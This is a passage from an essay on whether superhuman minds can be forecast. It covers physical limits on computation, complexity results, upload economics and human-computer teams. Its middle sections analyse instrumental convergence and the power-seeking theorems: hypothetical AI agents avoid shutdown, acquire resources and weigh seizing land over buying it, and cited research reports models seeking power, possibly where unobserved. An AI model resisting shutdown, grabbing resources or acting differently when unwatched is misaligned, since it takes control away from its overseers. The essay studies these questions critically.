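Nielsen's example from computer science was Succinct Circuit Value. The problem is to find the output of a logic circuit, given only a compressed description of its wiring. A few pages can describe a circuit with 2³⁰⁰ gates, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Theorists have proved that the time an ordinary computer needs for the hardest cases grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length. The standard proof covers only ordinary deterministic machines, so Nielsen seems to have been mistaken in writing that it also covers quantum computers. In 1998 the quantum version was a conjecture that most experts believed.

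Vinge once suggested that any goal a human could state and objectively check would be attainable after the singularity. He later granted that Nielsen had found good examples of clear goals that would be unattainable.

### The energy and speed of computation

Erasing information has a minimum cost in energy, as the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one, so a bit that a computer erases must leave a trace somewhere. If the trace goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, it raises their entropy by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At temperature T, this means at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is

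1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The figure assumes that the computer discards the bit and that its surroundings are at 300 kelvin. In deep space, at about 3 kelvin, erasing a bit could take a hundredth of the energy. The limit also applies only to erasing. An operation such as NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information and has no minimum energy requirement. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation using only reversible operations. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, recounts that von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that the limit applied to every logical operation. A forecast based on that speculation would have set a limit on thought per joule that doesn't exist.

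Lloyd derived a limit on computing speed from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a distinguishably different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer has to make such a change to flip a bit, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. A kilogram of matter contains 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², so a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

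To reach this speed, the computer would have to use all the energy in its mass for the calculation. Ordinary computers leave nearly all of that energy in the mass of their particles and use billions of electrons to store one bit. Lloyd warned that nobody may ever reach the limit, although experimenters had already flipped single quantum bits as fast as the energy involved allowed.

Present machines are nowhere near either limit. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second on 1,000 watts, or roughly 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. This is about 150 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Each operation discards many bits, but even if it discards a thousand, the chip still uses about 150,000 times the minimum. If the chip and its cooling weighed only a kilogram, and each of its operations counted as several thousand of Lloyd's, it would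 still fall short of Lloyd's limit by a factor of more than 10³¹. Closing that gap would take more than 200 years if speed doubled every two years.

### Forecasting a chaotic system

Even a computer at Lloyd's limit would forecast some things poorly. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast soon depends on details too fine for anyone to have measured.

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 8°C. If the thermometers are wrong by an eighth of a degree at the start, the error has to grow 64-fold, which is six doublings, so the forecast lasts 12 days. Thermometers 1,000 times more accurate would add about ten doublings, or 20 days, and a further thousandfold improvement would add only another 20. Forecasting a year ahead would require knowing the starting temperature to within about 10⁻⁵⁴ of a degree,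 but temperature is an average over jostling molecules and has no meaning at that precision.

The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large ones. Each improvement in measurement would then extend forecasts by less than the one before, and detailed forecasts might never reach much beyond a few weeks.

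Intelligence helps very little with long-range weather forecasts because the forecaster lacks information, and thinking cannot supply it. A superhuman mind could forecast something less sensitive to initial conditions, such as the average temperature in July. It might also intervene, since small, well-timed pushes can hold some chaotic systems on a chosen course, but it would have to keep measuring and correcting. If human affairs a year from now depend on the path of a particular storm, a superhuman mind that leaves the weather alone will know about as little as we do about that part of the future.

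### Proved limits and believed limits

Lloyd's limit applies to operations, so whether it rules out a task depends on how many operations the task needs. Trying every 256-bit encryption key takes about 10⁷⁷ attempts. At one operation per attempt, a kilogram of matter computing at Lloyd's limit would need seven billion billion years. But a quantum search method that Lov Grover published in 1996 needs only about 3 × 10³⁸ steps, which the same kilogram could perform in under a trillionth of a second. Showing that a task is beyond any intelligence therefore requires a proof that covers every method of doing it.

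A proof published in November 2026 limits how efficiently any intelligence can multiply matrices, the tables of numbers that computers multiply constantly. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the history. The obvious method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected the lowest possible value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, and on 24 November it published the proof that no method can have a lower exponent.

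According to the theorem, multiplying the tables takes at least ½n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For tables with 10,000 rows, this is 500 million. The obvious method takes a trillion, so the theorem leaves room for much better methods, but no mind will ever multiply the tables with only 400 million. The theorem covers methods that use ordinary arithmetic and get the exact answer for every pair of tables. A mind could still accept an approximate answer or use a shortcut for tables that are mostly zeros.

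Experts thought multiplying whole numbers was harder than it is, whereas they had expected matrix multiplication to be easier than it is. The school method takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. Mathematicians believed for millennia that nothing was faster, until a 23-year-old found a better method in 1960, as Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. By 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had reduced the time to about n log n, and most experts thought no method could be faster. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that is. Harvey (2026) remarked in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that this result, unlike most of the other astonishing ones OpenAI released with it, was not supposed to be true.

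The first version of the method changes n log n to n(log n)^(1−ε), where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². Even for numbers a trillion bits long, this saves less than one part in 10⁵⁴. Harvey still called the improvement enormous, because earlier ones had been mathematically much smaller, and he considered the value of ε irrelevant.

The same release included a faster Fourier transform, the calculation that splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the two methods broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, but knew of no direct practical use for them. In November OpenAI made a much larger improvement to the Fourier transform, lowering the number of operations for N samples from about N log N to about N times the square root of log N. It also proved that this is essentially the minimum in the standard model. For a million samples, the new method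 reduces the number of operations by a factor of at most four or five.

Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that the Fourier transform of N numbers requires about N log N operations. His proof was correct, but Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that it assumed the calculation never multiplies by a constant larger than 1 in absolute value. The method behind OpenAI's claim has to use larger constants. A proved limit therefore applies to any intelligence, but only where the proof's assumptions hold.

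Often, the main evidence for a conjectured limit on computing is that capable people have looked for a faster method and not found one. This is reasonable evidence that people will not find one in the next few years, but much weaker evidence that a more capable mind would not.

The most famous conjecture of this kind is that P is not equal to NP or, roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was that the time needed to find values that make a logical formula true grows exponentially with the number of variables (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted it in October 2026. A month later, both proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P is not equal to NP. The theorem shows that computing the permanent, a function of an n-by-n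 table, takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of n (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026).

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported lowering his confidence that P is not equal to NP from 97% to 95% after the October result, then raising it to 96% after the November one. It seems sensible to treat a conjectured limit this way, as a probability to be revised when new results appear. A limit can also still hold in practice after it has been refuted in theory. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm for logical formulas tries every possibility on any formula that could fit in a computer's memory.

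### If physics changes

Landauer's and Lloyd's limits follow from the laws of physics by sound mathematics, but those laws rest on experiment, not proof. Vinge raised this objection in his reply to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, suggesting that some of what we regard as "immutable barriers may simply be misconceptions on our part".

In 1862 Lord Kelvin argued that the sun had almost certainly not been shining for 500 million years, because no source of energy he knew of could have lasted that long. He didn't know about nuclear fusion, which has kept the sun shining for 4.6 billion years. Like Morgenstern's theorem, Kelvin's limit failed because of an assumption, in his case that he knew every source of energy.

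But new physics can also add limits. Newton's theory allowed signals of any speed, and relativity ruled out signals faster than light. Before quantum mechanics, nobody had reason to think that a perfect copying machine was impossible. A new theory also has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed it, so a machine that exceeded the speed of light would probably have to work in conditions that no one has yet tested. The objection is a good reason not to be 100% certain of any physical limit, but it doesn't justify giving a superhuman mind even odds of breaking one.

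The matrix theorem would still be true if the known laws of physics were revised. It could become less relevant, though, if the new physics let someone build a device that the theorem's model of arithmetic doesn't describe.

### Whether the limits say anything about society

Nielsen admitted that his constraints were "arguably not so interesting", and most of them are of little interest to society. For example, the limit on computing speed is 10³¹ times higher than a government's computers can reach, so it doesn't help the government plan for superhuman AI.

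The speed of light limits how quickly distant minds can communicate. Light takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel around the Earth's surface to the opposite side. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, like the prisoner in Vinge's 1993 essay, this would feel like more than 18 hours, and a reply would take a day and a half. Such minds could not hold a worldwide conversation at the speed they think. Whatever their goals or intelligence, they would have to live close together or make most decisions without consulting distant colleagues. Vinge speculated that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster.

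Heat limits growth on Earth. People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the sun. If energy use doubled every two years, as the economy might in Hanson's fast scenario, it would equal the absorbed sunlight in about 25 years. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, and the planet would have to warm by roughly 50°C to radiate it away. An economy growing that fast would therefore have to get much more value from each joule, slow down within a few decades, or move most of its activity off the planet.

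## What economics, selection and common goals allow us to predict

Physical limits show what no mind can do, but a forecaster also wants to know what superhuman minds would choose to do. People have tried to predict this from economics and natural selection, from the goals that builders give their machines, and from the means that almost any goal would require. Each method relies on assumptions about a superior mind's situation or goals, so the forecaster doesn't have to follow its thoughts, but those assumptions could be false.

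### Copied minds and falling wages

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) gives the most detailed economic forecast. Hanson supposed that artificial intelligence would be too hard to design, but that engineers would learn to model brain cells well enough to copy a person's brain into a computer. The copy, which he called an upload, would behave as the person did, even if nobody understood how the brain worked as a whole. Engineers could run it much faster than a brain, which would make it weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, and they could copy it as often as they liked.

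Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She doesn't mind whether more people like her exist, and she agrees to a new copy whenever it could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, and it can pay for its hardware with a loan against its future wages. She therefore keeps agreeing to copies until their numbers push lawyers' pay down to the lowest amount she would live on. Most lawyers might refuse to be copied, but copies of a few willing ones could fill the profession.

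Hanson later told Gizmodo that the wage would settle at the cost of running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two good workers to compete for the job. Suppose the hardware costs $3,000 a year, the extra is $500 a year, and training a lawyer costs $1 million, or $100,000 a year over a ten-year career. If there is only one copy, it must charge $103,500 a year. With 100 copies, each must charge $4,500, and with a million copies, $3,500.10.

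Selection would then change what uploads want. Copies inherit their original's values almost perfectly, and the values that spread are those of uploads who invest in more copies whenever that is profitable. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth. One doubles its wealth every year, while the other takes more holidays and increases its wealth by only 90% a year. After fifty years, the first will own 93% of their combined wealth. Hanson concluded that uploads would give up luxuries that didn't make them more productive, and would not much mind if a copy that had run out of money was deleted. He didn't expect them to become as poor as possible, because a lineage that copied itself recklessly would also lose out.

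Hanson expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*. The economist Bryan Caplan started from the same premise but objected, in a 2016 review for Econlib, that selection would favour the most docile, robot-like people, which would contradict much of Hanson's detailed account of how the copies live. Caplan still accepted the basic forecast, which he restated in another Econlib post as a world where intelligent machines earn only their subsistence while a much smaller number of humans consume well above it.

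Hanson recognised that the forecast could fail if governments banned or taxed copying. He thought a ban without worldwide agreement would only delay uploads until another country made them. He also expected the upload era to end once people could design human-level AI or substantially redesign minds. He found it "particularly hard to project beyond this point", which is about where Vinge's strong superhumanity begins.

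### When machines lower wages

Engineers have since built very capable AI without copying a human brain. The argument about wages still applies, because developers can copy an AI program at least as easily as an upload. The research group Epoch AI has published a version of the argument for AI that can replace human labour completely. Deploying such AI widely would be like adding an enormous number of workers, so wages would fall unless capital or technology grew comparably fast.

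Suppose AI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000, in a standard model where owners of capital receive a third of all income. If the stock of factories, land and equipment stays the same, the wage falls to a tenth of its old level, because it varies with the cube root of capital per worker. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage doesn't fall. But capital growth protects the wage only while AI workers are hard to produce. If making one costs less than the wage it would earn, firms will keep making them until the wage falls to that cost.

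The forecast also assumes that machines can do nearly every job. Machines that do only some jobs can raise pay in others, as Hanson explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. For example, mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers but raised the wages of machinists and car designers. Hanson modelled both effects in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* and found that human wages could rise at first, then fall as computers took over most jobs. Rising wages today are therefore poor evidence against a later fall. Some human wages might stay high if rich customers still wanted people to serve them. Anyone who owned land or shares in the right businesses could live well without working.

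In the same IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson used history to forecast how fast such an economy would grow. He estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and every 900 years among farmers, and that output has doubled about every 15 years under modern industry. Growth became roughly 250 times faster, then 60 times faster. He wrote that another such jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, although his figures give three weeks to three months. Two earlier jumps are very little evidence about the size of a third. If energy use grew as fast as this economy, it would reach the heat limit within a little over three years.

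### More's surge

In 1998 the philosopher Max More used economics to argue that change would be slower. He was sure human-level AI would arrive, but he expected a "Surge", not a singularity. A superintelligence would need money, supplies and the cooperation of people and firms, and it would have to wait for the results of experiments. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

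Suppose a new battery takes ten months to develop, with four months of thinking and six of waiting for tests and deliveries. A mind that thinks a million times faster will still need six months, so the project goes only 1.7 times as fast.

The calculation assumes that better thinking can't shorten the wait. A superhuman mind might design a battery that needed fewer tests, or build a faster laboratory. Benford made a similar argument about dependence on ordinary people, and Vinge replied that superhuman minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure. Vinge also expected new technologies to be so much better, and so easy to install, that people would adopt them even where they had invested heavily in old ones. More himself made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology when superintelligence arrived.

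More argued that the effect of superintelligences on the world would depend on how many there were as well as how far they outperformed people. He expected a single one to make little difference. But if copying is as cheap as Hanson supposed, there could soon be millions, and they could run many experiments at once, though each experiment would take as long as before. More's argument is a good reason to expect a delay between superhuman thought and physical change. The delay should be shortest in mathematics and software and longest in heavy industry, but it may shrink once machines no longer depend on human factories.

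### The track hypothesis

In 1998, Bostrom proposed that people could forecast the future from the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence. Under what he called the track hypothesis, each plausible set of values corresponds to a track, and once events are on a track, they continue to its end.

The hypothesis holds only if builders make no serious mistake about the values they install and the superintelligence keeps those values. Bostrom thought it would keep them. He saw no reason to suppose that any sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and adopt a worthier purpose, since the wish to do so was at most a feature of human psychology. He thought a superintelligence could have the goal of turning the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one with that goal.

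The hypothesis also depends on one set of values winning. If there are ten plausible sets, a forecaster has ten tracks to consider. If ten groups instead bargain over the world's resources and divide them in steps of 10%, there are 92,378 possible divisions. A forecaster might still predict that the groups will strike a bargain, but would need to know their relative power to predict much about the result.

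Bostrom was more confident that, on many tracks, a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Whether it wanted happiness or park benches, it could make more with the matter of many stars. At half the speed of light, the expansion would cover the galaxy in about 150,000 years. The prediction would fail if the superintelligence had a goal it could achieve at home, or if it disliked changing other planets.

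The apparent absence of aliens is a weak test of Bostrom's prediction. A civilisation anywhere in the galaxy that started expanding like this a million years ago should have reached Earth by now. Vinge had suggested that older civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with, but Bostrom rejected this because he expected them to spread. In his reply to the novelist David Brin, Vinge wrote that intelligence leading to self-destruction would explain the silence better than the singularity does. Civilisations might also simply be extremely rare, in which case the silence isn't evidence against Bostrom's prediction.

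### The same first step

A forecaster who doesn't know a mind's goal can still ask what almost any goal would require. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have certain basic drives even if nobody built them in. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists these drives as self-improvement, preserving one's goals, self-protection, acquiring resources and behaving as a rational economic agent. Bostrom's 2012 instrumental convergence thesis covers a similar set and adds the pursuit of better technology. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of π would have a reason to acquire more computers. It would also have a reason to protect itself because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, 2022).

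Suppose three agents want to plant trees, clean beaches and calculate digits of π. Each has one robot and ten days. On any day, a robot can either do one unit of its owner's work or build another robot. An agent that builds for n days and then works for the rest produces 2ⁿ × (10 − n) units. If it starts work at once, it produces 10. If it builds for eight days, it has 256 robots and produces 512 units in the last two, which is the most it can achieve. (Building for nine days gives the same total.)

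All three agents should therefore spend the first eight days building robots. An observer can predict this without knowing each agent's goal, but can't tell from watching them build whether an agent will produce trees or digits on the ninth day. The agents also have a common reason to avoid being switched off. An agent that will lose all its robots after the fifth day can produce at most 16 units, which is 496 fewer than it could produce by staying on.

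The result depends on each agent always wanting more. An agent that wants only five trees can plant them with its original robot, and one that wants a world with few robots has a reason not to build any. The result also depends on having enough time, because an agent with only two days gains nothing by building robots first.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues stated the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals and asked which actions would be best for most goals.

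Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and settle in one of two places there. It cares only about where it ends up, and the three final states are worth 3, 2 and 1 to it, in some order. Shutdown is best in two of the six possible orders, and a place in the room is best in the other four. The theorems extend this counting to much more complicated situations. If the options on one path include a relabelled copy of the options on another, at least as many rearrangements of the agent's values favour the path with more options as favour the other. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but did not prove it.

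Thorstad (2026) argued in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such results fall well short of showing that AI will seize control from humanity. Power might be useful for most goals even if most agents don't pursue it, and agents might pursue some power without attempting a takeover. For example, Thorstad would find money useful, but even with no risk of being caught, would not rob a bank to get it.

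He also showed that the count depends on how one describes shutdown. Suppose that instead of switching off, the agent enters a "Dreamland" that it can never leave, where it can settle into any of eight harmless states, such as counting sheep. With the two places in the room, this makes ten final states, and one of the Dreamland states is best in 80% of the possible orders. If the count is a good guide to behaviour, we could easily make AI safe by offering it many ways of doing nothing. But if an intelligent agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike, the original count isn't a good guide either. A forecaster who gives even odds to every item on a list has the same problem, because the forecast depends on how the list is drawn up.

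Thorstad also objects that nobody draws an agent's values at random. A person who sees an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour one of the three crimes, but this doesn't make decent people lucky to be decent, because their upbringing matters more than the number of crimes available. Anyone making a forecast about AI likewise has to consider how developers train it.

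This is a strong objection to using the theorems alone, but training may encourage power-seeking. Thorstad reported that the language model GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes research in which language models trained to maximise their score in games took the most power-seeking actions. It also warns that penalising such behaviour could teach a model to seek power where nobody is watching.

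Whether an agent resists shutdown also depends on what else it values. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that showing survival is useful for one goal proves little without assumptions about the agent's other goals and their weights. The tree-planting agent would lose 496 trees by letting its owner switch it off after five days. If it values obeying its owner as much as 600 trees, it will accept the loss.

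Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, studied agents with randomly chosen desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that he found random desires bias agents toward certain choices but don't guarantee them. The biases included keeping their present desires and preferring choices that leave more options for later. But Gallow also argued that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

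Tarsney (2025) defended a limited version of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He measured an agent's power by the range of probabilities it could give to different outcomes. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position improves the agent's control in every direction, it is almost certain to be chosen. These results assume that the agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

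Most real choices involve giving up some options to get others, and Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every such choice in a way that predicts what random agents will do. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of the other three. Position B lets it raise any one outcome's chance to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will choose A because it can avoid that outcome completely. An agent that likes only one will choose B because its chance of getting that outcome is a half instead of a third. A forecaster who doesn't know which type is more common can't say which position offers more power in a sense that predicts behaviour.

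The exception is an agent with a good chance of getting almost absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome it wants. An agent with almost any goal would want such power, unless getting it required a large sacrifice or the agent already expected to get most of what it wanted. Tarsney thought that power-seeking would be harder to predict in a world with many competitors, where no agent could hope for near-absolute power and pursuing it would be risky.

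### Yudkowsky's counterclaim

In his 1998 commentary, Yudkowsky rejected most arguments of this kind. He thought that people's assumptions about the world ultimately come from evolution, the familiar physics of large objects, or game theory among mortals, and that none of these would survive the singularity. He expected superintelligent design to overrule evolution. His example for physics was a basketball in flight, which uses a vast number of particles to trace a simple curve. He thought a superintelligence would find a better use for those particles. On game theory, he asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or more than one agent.

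His claim about evolution is too broad. Selection requires inheritance, variation and different rates of growth, and Hanson's lineages of uploads have all of these even if every upload understands exactly what is happening. A superintelligence could stop selection by making copies that never changed and preventing anyone else from competing with them. If it has competitors it can't control, it will still be subject to selection, however intelligent it is.

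Yudkowsky was right that a forecaster shouldn't assume there will still be basketballs, offices or human bodies, but whatever replaces them will have to obey the same limits on energy and speed. These limits also give a fairly firm answer to his question about resources, which is that they will run short for any civilisation whose demand keeps growing exponentially. A civilisation expanding at constant speed reaches eight times as much space after 200 years as after 100. If its demand doubles every two years, that demand grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over the same century.

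Yudkowsky also proposed a useful test for an argument about life after the singularity, which is whether you could program it into an AI with no built-in assumptions. Hanson's claim that some uploads would value even a hard life fails the test because it relies on human nature. The robot-building example passes because it needs only a goal and arithmetic. Yudkowsky imagined the singularity reshaping the Earth and Sun into computing elements. He could expect this only by assuming that a superintelligence would want more computing power, which is an argument from common means.

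### Many minds or one

These methods can give opposite forecasts because they rest on different assumptions about who holds power. Hanson's economy has many competing minds, so selection determines which values spread, whereas in Bostrom's forecast the dominant values come first and determine everything else. Bostrom granted that economic reasoning would help predict how independent competitors would behave, but he suspected there might not be any.

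Competition needn't eliminate a strange goal. A mind that spends a tenth of its income on park benches will fall behind a rival that invests everything. But a patient mind with the same goal could also invest everything, then build its benches once it was safe from competitors. Selection therefore removes impatience more reliably than it removes strange goals. A forecaster may be able to predict how such minds will behave while they compete without knowing what they will do afterwards.

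Sandberg argued in 1998 that one small group was unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else, because advanced projects need specialists in many fields and a dominant group would have to detect and stop every rival. The United States had not been able to stop its rivals from developing nuclear weapons. His point about specialists is weaker if a small group can make a million copies of an AI that knows every field, and the very rapid takeoff Vinge expected would leave rivals little time to catch up.

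The number of powerful minds also affects whether they would trade with people or rob them. Hanson expected machines to keep the peace if they were well integrated into society. He wrote that one reason short people don't plan to kill all the tall people is that some other group might be next. Suppose an agent wants people's land, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, and can either buy it for 100 units or seize it for 5. If the agent is one of many, seizing the land might carry a 10% risk that the others will unite and destroy 1,000 units of its property. The expected cost of seizing it is then 105, so the agent should buy. If the agent is powerful enough to cut the risk to 1%, the expected cost falls to 15, and it has no reason to buy.

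## Networks, human-computer teams, brain interfaces and biology as routes

People would find it easier to guess a superior mind's goals if it had started out as a human mind. Vinge thought in 1993 that this might well happen, because amplifying human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road to the achievement of superhumanity than pure AI". An AI researcher has to work out what a mind is and then build one, whereas amplification starts with a mind that already works. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, even without a network connection.

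Vinge turned to biology for precedent, which he admitted was conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an addition to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms drives evolution.

A working mind is a good starting point only if engineers can change it. They can alter any part of a program and run it again within the hour. They can't do this to a brain, they don't know what most of its connections do, and some changes would take decades to show results. Engineers may be able to build a more capable mind without first improving the brain, just as people built passenger aircraft without first breeding larger birds.

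Vinge didn't want anyone to do less AI research. He wanted people to notice that work on networks and interfaces, which looked mundane, could lead to the same place, and he suggested these projects:

- programs that combine human intuition with computing power on problems people usually leave to machines, such as searching for the best combination of many settings
- closer partnerships between artists and computers
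- chess tournaments for teams of people and computers
- interfaces that don't tie the user to a desk
- decision-support systems that the user guides as much as they inform the user
- office networks that make a team more effective than its members
- the worldwide Internet, used as a combined human and machine tool
- artificial limbs connected to nerves
- direct links into the brain at low data rates
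- a link through the optic nerve at a high data rate
- experiments in which an animal embryo's brain grows with access to simulated neural structures

Some of these are now ordinary. A smartphone gives its owner roughly what the chimpanzee Norman had in Vinge's first published story about amplification, a wireless link to an enormous store of facts. Looking things up has not made people superhuman, so the more ambitious projects are a better test of his argument.

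### The Internet as a mind

Vinge thought the Internet was progressing fastest of everything on the list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". His evidence was USENET, an early network of discussion groups. He believed computer systems would have collapsed under their own complexity if administrators could not have asked USENET's "group mind" for help. In 2008 he told Orban that the hundreds of millions of people then online were collectively wiser and more intelligent than any elite.

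Two years later, Vinge (2010) was more cautious. He still called the combination of people and the cloud evidence of radical intellectual change, but observed that the human side would never have more than a few billion members, however good the network, while the machine side had much more room to grow.

Nobody has a test for whether a network is awake, but it is easier to judge whether the people it connects can do intellectual work that none of them could do alone. In 1999, more than 50,000 people voted over the Internet on moves in a chess game against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. They lost after four months and 62 moves, but Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Ten years later, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a known theorem in combinatorics. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments and had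 most of a proof. They included Gowers and Terence Tao, either of whom might have done this alone, but probably not as quickly.

These groups were faster or stronger than most of their members, but they fell well short of superhuman intelligence. The Internet's largest contribution to superhuman intelligence may be indirect, because its users wrote much of the text on which developers later trained language models.

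### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups of three people, giving them tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. According to the summary in *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024), a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' results. It correlated 0.52 with performance on a separate, more complex task, but only 0.15 with the members' average IQ and 0.19 with the highest IQ in the group. Groups scored higher when members shared the talking equally and were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

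*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a single factor. How members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. But Rowe and colleagues point out that all 22 studies came from the same research team, and that most of the published studies the paper left out disagree with its conclusions. In one of those omitted studies, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta attributed about 80% of the differences between groups to their members' IQs.

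In *g versus c* (2021), Rowe, Hattie and Hester combined results for 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on other tasks. The factor therefore accounted for 7% of the variation in performance (the square of the correlation), compared with 27% in Woolley's experiment. In their 2024 experiment, Rowe and colleagues found two factors instead of one, though they tested only 29 groups.

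Even if the single factor is real, it only measures how groups perform relative to one another. A group can rank above every other group and still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone. Vinge wanted teams that were "more effective than their component members", and testing for that requires comparing each team with its own members.

In *The Task Space*, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 1,231 people do 20 kinds of task, either alone or in groups of three or six, and compared each group's score with the best score from an equal number of people working alone. Depending on the task, the groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

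The best predictor of a group's performance was whether people could recognise a correct answer when they saw it. Groups did very well at unscrambling words, because once one member solves an anagram, everyone can see that the answer is right. They did badly at moral dilemmas. Making words from letters and writing advertisements both take some creativity, but groups beat the best individual only at making words, because nobody could prove which advertisement would sell more. Emily Hu said in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals* that pooling different perspectives was "a double-edged sword", because it is also inefficient and can cause conflict.

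For some work, the best individual is also a low standard for judging a group. When the task was to think of categories for food, groups had about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual, but three people working separately could produce up to three times as many if none of their ideas overlapped.

Teams of AI agents seem to have a similar limit. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams did three exercises that psychologists had designed for people, such as ranking supplies for survival on the Moon. They consistently matched or beat their average member but not their best one. Vinge had hoped that software could separate team members' expertise from their egos. AI agents presumably have little ego, so something else must also stop a team from making full use of its best member.

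The Internet route therefore looks most promising in mathematics and programming, where one person can find an answer and thousands can check it. A question such as how to treat a superhuman mind is more like the moral dilemmas, so the route looks much less promising there.

### Chess with a computer partner

Vinge had imagined chess tournaments for people with computers in his 1984 novel *The Peace War*. When he proposed them in earnest in 1993, programs could beat almost everyone but not yet the champions, and he asked how much better a person could play with such a program's help. (Eight years earlier, Kasparov had played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game.)

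Kasparov tried the idea himself in June 1998, when he and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, each with a computer beside the board. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but this match ended 3–3. Much of Kasparov's usual advantage had come from calculating more accurately, and the computers now did that for both players.

In 2005 the website Playchess held an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won. The amateurs were very good at choosing which positions their programs should examine more deeply and at comparing the results. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a computer and a good method could beat a strong computer alone, or even a strong player with a computer and a worse method.

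This advantage shrank as the programs made fewer mistakes that a person could correct. In a similar tournament in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best human-computer team came third.

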